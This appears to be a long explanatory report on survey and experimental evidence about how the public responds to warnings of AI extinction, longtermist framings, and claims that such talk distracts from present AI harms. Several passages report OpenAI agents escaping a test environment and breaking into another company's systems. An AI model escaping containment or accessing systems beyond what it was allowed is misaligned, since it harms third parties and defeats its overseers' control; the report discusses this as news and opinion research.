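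The evidence that the public likes longtermism least still comes mainly from Rethink's 2024 pilots, which Rethink warned readers not to rely on too heavily until it had repeated and extended them. Its next published tests were of slogans for effective altruism. Moss (2025), in *Framing EA*, reported that Americans responded worse to slogans containing "doing good better" than to the alternatives, and a second experiment with 1,006 people confirmed this. According to the project's Manifund funding page, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, the next studies would probably compare AI framings with general effective altruism ones.

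### "Existential" or "catastrophic"

The pilot results were more encouraging for the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Rethink gave "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" the same description, so any difference between them came from the name. With no description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored just below the two names for evidence-based giving, while "existential security" did relatively poorly. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill described earlier tests by Rethink in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both beat "existential risk". "Catastrophic" may do better because more people know what it means.

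"Existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" aren't synonyms, though, because humanity could recover from a global catastrophe. An advocate who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but talks about "catastrophic risk" because it polls better is understating their view.

The high score for "AI safety" shows that it is an appealing name for a campaign, at least in Britain, but not that people accept the argument about extinction. Hardly anyone is against safety, and a person can like the sound of AI safety while thinking mainly of self-driving cars.

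### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only extinction ends humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. With today's population, that catastrophe would kill about 6.6 billion people, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. Anyone who counts only deaths should therefore judge the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead to be about four times as bad as the step from 80 percent to everyone.

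Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said which step was worse. The researchers counted those who chose the step from 80 percent dying to everyone dying as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants got a different version of the scenario. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
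|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not tested | not tested |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. Schubert and colleagues think the victims' deaths dominate people's judgment. This would explain why the loss of the species stands out more when the victims are zebras, since people feel less for 80 percent of zebras than for 80 percent of humans. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the share who saw extinction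 as uniquely bad doubled in the British sample. The increase in the American sample was smaller and not statistically significant.

The reminder was that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. It raised the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad by more than 20 percentage points in both Britain and the United States, so many people had apparently not been thinking about the future. But about half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first 80 percent of deaths mattered more than the last 20 percent.

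The people in the last column came from the effective altruism newsletter and from social media groups about existential risk. Only 28 of them answered the unprompted version, so the 86 percent is imprecise, but still far from 19 or 23 percent. People who work on these risks may find the loss of the future so obvious that they forget to mention it, or they may mention it constantly and not understand why others aren't moved.

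This matters less for a speaker who warns that AI could kill everyone, since most people think extinction would be bad. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 66 to 70 percent of Americans and Chinese said that extinction within about a century would be bad, roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6 to 9 percent said it would be good.

Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad. Among the most strongly endorsed were that it would violate our duty to protect future generations, that all human progress would be lost, and that the people who died would suffer. As with the reminder, people seem to care about the future more readily when someone else brings it up.

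Teaching people to calculate expected value was less persuasive. Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a 10-to-15-minute lesson in the method, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by how much is at stake. Most passed the practice questions. Those who took the lesson gave extinction no higher priority relative to other issues than a group that had no lesson. Their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction this century was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the other group.

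In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This led them to set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5 percent compared with 20 percent among people who weren't asked about the city first. But when they had to choose, they gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did.

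### The case for explaining it anyway

MacAskill defended longtermism by arguing that it can be an ordinary idea. By 2022 he was promoting a weaker version, that society should do much more to protect future generations, and he talked about grandchildren and their grandchildren. He thought small changes in wording could matter enormously, such as between "future generations" and "the unborn". The three messages that did best in Rethink's earlier tests seemed to support him, but two were mainly about danger, none mentioned AI, and they concerned a much nearer future than the thousands of years in the 2024 description. One was a warning that pandemics and other events could threaten humanity's long-term future, another was a warning that your children or grandchildren could well face such a threat, and the third was a call for a good future for "the children of their children".

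Other defenders think longtermism is more hopeful. Many people have learned to ignore warnings that the world will end, and a future worth protecting may appeal to them more. The last row of the table is probably the best evidence for this, since two-thirds or more of every group found extinction uniquely bad when a wonderful future was at stake. But participants had to take that future as given, and an advocate would have to convince people of it. In a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse.

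Syropoulos and colleagues tested whether a short explanation could increase agreement with longtermism, using the first ten minutes of a recorded lecture by MacAskill. In all three experiments, Americans who watched it agreed more with longtermist statements afterward. The third experiment was the fairest test because the comparison group also watched a philosophy lecture, on another subject. Average agreement was 71 out of 100 after MacAskill's lecture and 66 after the other one. Reading four pages from *What We Owe the Future* raised agreement in one experiment but had no detectable effect in another.

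The lecture had mixed effects on what people did. In the second experiment, participants could pledge part of a possible $10 prize to the Long-Term Future Fund, and those who had watched MacAskill's lecture pledged slightly more. In the third, they could do tedious number-sorting tasks to earn money for the same fund, and both groups volunteered for about 3.4 tasks out of 15. Syropoulos and colleagues took all these measurements right after the lecture, when viewers may have been inclined to agree with the lecturer, so the results don't show whether any effect lasted.

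*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used a story adapted from MacAskill's book. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path, where a child would later cut herself on the pieces, and considered whether it mattered if this happened in a week or in a century. They then wrote briefly about future people. In a nationally representative sample, they expressed more concern for future generations than a comparison group, but their support for policies to protect those generations was not significantly higher. In an earlier online sample, support for such policies had also been significantly higher.

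Longtermism's defenders also say that concern for the future has broad appeal. In one of Law and colleagues' surveys, about 23 percent of Americans felt strongly responsible for future people, whether those people would live in a thousand years or in a million. Many more supported the survey's 20 policies. At least 70 percent of Americans supported each one, and a majority of Republicans supported all but one. But Law and colleagues had picked the 20 most popular policies from a list of 50, and people could support some of them, such as making federal judges retire at 75, without caring about the distant future.

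In a separate survey, Americans underestimated support for these policies by 28 to 46 percentage points. Law and Syropoulos (2026) note that people rarely voice concern for future generations in conversation, in the media or in politics, which may be why others assume it is rare. When Law and colleagues showed participants the true figures, the participants' own support for the policies rose. Advocates who want to invoke future generations may therefore do better to tell people that most of their neighbors already care than to teach them longtermist philosophy.

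## Whether extinction warnings change what people believe

Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Polls are poor at showing why people change their minds, so they are weak evidence that campaigners' warnings of extinction caused this concern.

In September 2026, a researcher quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he feared AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into another company's systems. Pollsters surveyed the public throughout the month. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as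 AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

### What the September polls asked

On September 13–15, within days of Amodei's appeal, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent chose "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" goes well beyond these results, because Public First asked how big the risk was rather than how people felt about it, and the most common answer, "moderate", was the mildest of the three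 worried ones.

The highest American figure came two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. In that poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Because the question was about what "could potentially" happen, someone who puts the chance at one in two hundred can honestly say they are concerned.

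Quinnipiac also asked respondents which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose the agents. Even if everyone who chose the agents was also concerned about human survival, at least 40 of the 73 percentage points who were concerned, more than half, must be people who did not choose the agents. Many of them may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot, or of a war, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about a machine that nobody controls.

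CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) came closer to measuring that fear. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. But this worry doesn't require any belief about extinction, since the harm could be as limited as an AI agent emptying someone's bank account.

In its daily question for September 10, 2026, YouGov asked Britons more bluntly whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording is clear about the outcome, but "realistic" is vague about the odds. Homeowners can think a fire is a realistic prospect, and buy insurance against it, without expecting one.

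### "Concerned", "likely" and a number

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities examined a new YouGov poll in which 18 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 28 percent somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink pointed out that people could be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they were about it. In its own survey of 2,444 adults, it asked about worry and probability separately. In their daily lives, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot.

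Answers about how "likely" extinction is are also hard to interpret. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 44 percent thought AI was very likely (17 percent) or somewhat likely (27 percent) to cause human extinction. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. When Rethink asked about the next 50 years, only 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely, and 9 percent thought so for the next 10 years. The answer options may also have affected the results, since a person who chose "somewhat likely" on one scale might well have chosen "slightly likely" on another.

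Asking people for a number avoids some of this vagueness, but the answers vary widely. In an American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent. Around 30 percent of respondents answered below 5 percent, including 13 percent who answered zero.

One set of opinions can produce very different headlines, all of them accurate. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 80 percent. The most common answer is 1 percent, the median is 15 percent, and the average is about 24 percent. If everyone at 10 percent or above counts as "concerned", 60 percent are concerned. If "likely" means at least an even chance, 30 percent think extinction is likely.

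Answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 percent of the public would name AI. When YouGov offered a list of threats the year before, about 17 percent picked AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, had also used open questions in earlier surveys, and about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI.

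This gap is larger than it looks, because nearly all of Rethink's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. Most threats should therefore have scored higher in Rethink's open-ended version. Climate change did, rising from 38 to 58 percent, but AI's share fell by about half. Rethink suggested that people may not think of extinction from AI until someone mentions it, or that they think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

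The 2023 survey offers some evidence on the embarrassment theory, because people who hide an opinion may still attribute it to others. Rethink asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans would consider extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was about 13 percent, while 9 percent of respondents said they considered it that likely themselves. A few people may have been hiding their concern, but respondents could instead have overestimated how worried everyone else was.

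The table lists the main questions, which come from different years and countries, so their results don't show a trend. The figure on American voters comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| What people said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73% |
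| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico poll in Anadolu Agency, US, September 2026 | 63% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 9% |
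| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction (from a list) | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 4% |

Neither the top row nor the bottom row is a good measure of how many people accept the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An advocate who wants to show that the public already agrees will quote the top row, and an opponent will quote the bottom one. The 27 percent figure is probably closer, though the survey question didn't give a date or specify how the extinction would happen.

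### Whether concern has risen

It's safer to follow one question over time than to compare results from different pollsters, which can show even the wrong direction of change. YouGov's 44 percent in 2023 and Jain's 27 percent in 2026 would suggest that belief in extinction had fallen sharply, though hardly anyone thinks it did.

The longest series of polls is British. In 2016, when YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 percent chose robots or AI. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise to about 17 percent. The 22-word statement on extinction came out that year, so the warnings may well have raised concern. But many people also became familiar with ChatGPT that year, and seeing it write a decent essay might have worried them without any expert warning.

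YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, only 18 percent of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned risks to humanity's survival. Half thought first of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs. Those figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, despite the apocalyptic headlines in between.

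Concern about AI in Britain was high well before the warnings of September 2026. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 percent of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 29 percent were very concerned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the September warnings.

American concern has probably grown since 2023. Early that year, a Monmouth University poll found 55 percent of Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and soon afterward YouGov found 46 percent on a similar question. The 9-point gap between those polls gives a rough idea of how much the wording and the pollster can matter. Quinnipiac's later figure of 73 percent is 18 points above the higher of the two, which is twice that gap.

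It's much less clear that the warnings of September 2026 caused a jump. Reuters reported that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since polling on the question began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (3 × √2), so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found no increase on a related question. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and in late September 53 percent did.

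These questions were about AI's effects in general, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. Someone might decide that AI is more likely to kill everyone and still find it useful for planning holidays. Other polls from the period are even less directly about extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October that 64 percent of Americans held that view, and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in the same article was mainly afraid of losing his job.

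Even a clear jump in fear of extinction could have several causes. People heard Amodei's appeal in the same few weeks as the resignation and the reports about OpenAI's agents, during an election campaign in which data centers had become an issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that since 2023 concern had risen among liberals but not conservatives, which is hard to explain if everyone heard the same warnings and believed them.

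Pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a burst of news, but they still couldn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the hack, because the two arrived together. Comparing people who followed the news with people who missed it wouldn't solve the problem either, since those who follow AI news may already have been more worried.

### An evening at Harvard

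A study of a single talk avoids some of these problems, because everyone in the room hears the same thing and other news has little time to affect their views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on March 11, 2026, where Soares was also the speaker. He spent about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

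In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer among those 89 rose one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

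That 20-point change in the median overstates how much the event persuaded people. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Because people chose from seven ranges, the median could only move in big steps, and a fairly small number of people near the middle were enough to move it into a higher range.

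The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

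Nine of the 15 near-newcomers changed their answer, and all nine moved up. If people who changed were equally likely to move either way, all nine would move up only once in 512 times (2⁹), so the talk almost certainly contributed to the shift. The result for experts is much weaker. The 20 percent who moved down were two people, and on the same assumption, both would move down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but they accept that the evidence for any downward trend is thin.

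The newcomers may have shifted because they had the most to learn and learned it, or because they were the least able to spot gaps in the argument of a practiced speaker who has written a book on the subject. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Changes in belief and confidence tended to go together, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people really updated their views. But people might also feel roughly this way after hearing one side of a dispute argued well.

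Explaining the argument may not raise people's estimates for long. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. If every exposure added 12 points and the increase lasted, the first group should have started with higher estimates. The effect may wear off, or later reading about objections may cancel it out. This is only weak evidence, because the groups may also have differed in other ways.

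The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent on a nearly identical question, although theirs didn't tell them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. A talk that changes the views of people who already take the danger seriously may have little effect on those who think the idea is silly and would never have come.

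Some people may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. After an hour of hearing that AI could kill everyone, they saw the same question again and could guess which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity would reduce the pressure to give that answer but not remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who weren't convinced were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the effect.

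Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and no follow-up. A better study would randomly assign people to this talk or to one on another subject, as Syropoulos and colleagues did with MacAskill's lecture, and then ask them again a month later. Kestin and Soares's study is still decent evidence that hearing the argument for an hour can raise the estimates of interested people who know little about it, at least immediately afterward.

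### What people object to

The attendees also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The share who agreed rose from 93 percent before the talk to 96 percent afterward, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. Agreement is lower among the general public, though most still agree. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 percent of American voters agreed. In another American survey that year, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40 percent agreed.

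Survey researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, to learn what opponents had against it. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

The most common objection (36 percent of them) was that other problems mattered more. Many considered AI less serious than pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison meant to make the risk sound serious gave them an argument against it. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. The objection was more common among younger people (43 percent) than older ones (28 percent). It is also consistent with YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 55 percent of Americans picked nuclear war as among the likeliest causes of extinction, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

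A person who makes this objection may think there is a real chance of an AI disaster and still refuse to rank it beside nuclear war. She might also happily support a law on safety tests. A better argument for the probability of extinction wouldn't address her objection. She would need to hear why AI deserves attention before, or as well as, the things she already worries about.

About 23 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them added that it was dangerous in other ways. The latter may have objected to the word "extinction" and might have agreed with a warning about severe harm.

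Another 22 percent said AI wasn't a threat yet. Many seemed to think this was reason enough to dismiss the risk, although a danger that takes years to prepare for is worth working on before it arrives. About 9 percent thought humans would always control AI, some because they believed a machine could do only what it was programmed to do. A similar share mentioned AI's benefits, and 5 percent thought AI couldn't do such harm.

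Advocates often worry about sounding like science fiction, but in the survey of 1,101 people, only about 3 percent of those who disagreed, or roughly ten people, mentioned it. Two people objected that AI has no body. Some of those who simply denied that AI could cause extinction may have been thinking of a film without saying so. People aren't always good at explaining their own opinions, and may give the first respectable reason that occurs to them. Answering every objection they listed might therefore not change their minds.

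The list also dates from 2023, and some of the objections are less convincing now. It is harder to believe that AI does only what people tell it to do after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company without either company knowing at first. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since. A new attempt might find fewer people saying "not yet", and the hack could explain that as much as any warning. The hack would not answer the people who think climate change is more urgent.

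## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Many of the Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement thought other problems mattered more. Some researchers who study how AI affects workers, minorities and elections go further and argue that warnings about extinction do damage by drawing attention away from harms AI is already causing.

The claim is that present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned about extinction. This is hard to check because nobody can observe a world without the warnings. Even if newspapers print more stories about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) this year than last, they might have printed still more without the warnings.

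The claim also has three versions, which need different evidence. The first is that people who read about extinction stop worrying about present harms, such as being unfairly rejected by hiring software. The second is that extinction takes up limited news coverage and legislative time. The third is that it draws away money and talent, as when a foundation or a graduate student chooses superintelligence over hiring software. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a parliament could spend a year on superintelligence while voters keep worrying about their jobs.

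### The complaint in 2023 and in 2026

The argument intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

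The 22-word statement got a similar response. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the signatories had singled out extinction when AI posed other serious risks, and when a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were already urgent.

That June, the scientific journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The fear also, it said, lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial therefore called for Britain's coming AI Safety Summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk*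 (2023) quoted this passage with apparent exasperation.

Müller and Spielkamp made a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written in 2025 for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems. They accept that AI has long-term risks but object that superintelligence gets "outsized attention", along with outsized funding and political access, while existing systems already need urgent regulation.

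The warnings of September 2026 revived the dispute. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought the warnings were sincere but wanted urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes instead. In October, Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that everyone else had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

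Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, went further. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever somebody says AI will kill everyone. There is little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

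Ball also thinks the warnings shift blame. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, many reports described a model that had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Readers who picture a runaway machine may be less likely to hold someone at OpenAI responsible than readers who picture a careless company. Counting headlines wouldn't reveal this shift in blame, because it could happen even if both groups gave the incident equal attention.

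### What alarming headlines do to other worries

The best evidence on individuals' views comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

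Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability, using the question of how likely it was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. That wording mixes causing an outcome with being able to cause it, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

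The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows those ratings.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
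| Can AI cause them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would they be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

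A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, three or four would probably pass that threshold by luck, which is why the adjusted values matter.

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, as the distraction claim predicts. It was significant before the adjustment and only just missed the threshold afterward. But the larger June experiment found a slight rise. June's participants were all American, so there could still be an effect confined to Britain.

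Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two as about equally significant, which is odd because existential harms could include the death of everyone.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes had announced the result almost as flatly on social media, and the paper's title is no more cautious. The experiments can't support a claim that strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

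One problem is that participants could give every risk a high rating. Someone who gave both deepfakes and extinction an 8 might still have time to write to a senator about only one of them. The distraction claim is mostly about which risks hold people's attention, and ratings like these measure that less well than they measure belief.

The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops a story about extinction will print something else, perhaps a story about deepfakes. Critics of the warnings worry that extinction stories take the place of such coverage. To test this, researchers would need to compare reading about extinction with reading about present harms. The experiments were also brief. Months of alarming coverage might reduce people's interest in smaller problems, or people might stop noticing the coverage.

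*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the dispute fairly. The experiments weigh against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but they leave open how it affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Room in the news

Extinction takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyzed a worldwide sample of articles and found that 50.6 percent were mainly about societal risks and 7.24 percent about existential ones. Even if every article about existential risks had been about societal risks instead, coverage of societal risks would have grown by only about a seventh.

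The space given to stories about extinction would matter much more to a neglected subject, such as environmental risks. These got 1.86 percent of the articles and could have had almost five times as much coverage with that space. Someone who campaigns about the water that data centers use therefore has a better reason to resent those stories than someone who campaigns about jobs, though there is no particular reason to think editors would have given the space to water.

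Coverage of present harms has grown alongside coverage of extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Unexplained mentions of "AI risks" also became more common, and readers could take them to mean almost anything.

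ChatGPT gave journalists more reason to write about every aspect of AI, so stories about extinction and stories about present harms could both have increased even if one kind displaced some of the other. These studies also predate September 2026, when the resignation at Anthropic set off a new burst of coverage. Nobody seems to have measured what that coverage displaced.

### Bills and summits

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that lawmakers had neglected present harms and found few. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized ones. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the 22-word statement, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

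European evidence is similar. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, warned in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) that talk of extinction could mislead governments that were still writing their laws. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had alluded to extinction in a major speech. But CEPS conceded that the alarm had not influenced the drafting of the EU's AI Act.

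Some lawmakers have also made the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

The British summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. This argument is a weaker answer to Nature's complaint about who gets invited, because the organizers of a summit on catastrophe will naturally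 invite people who study it.

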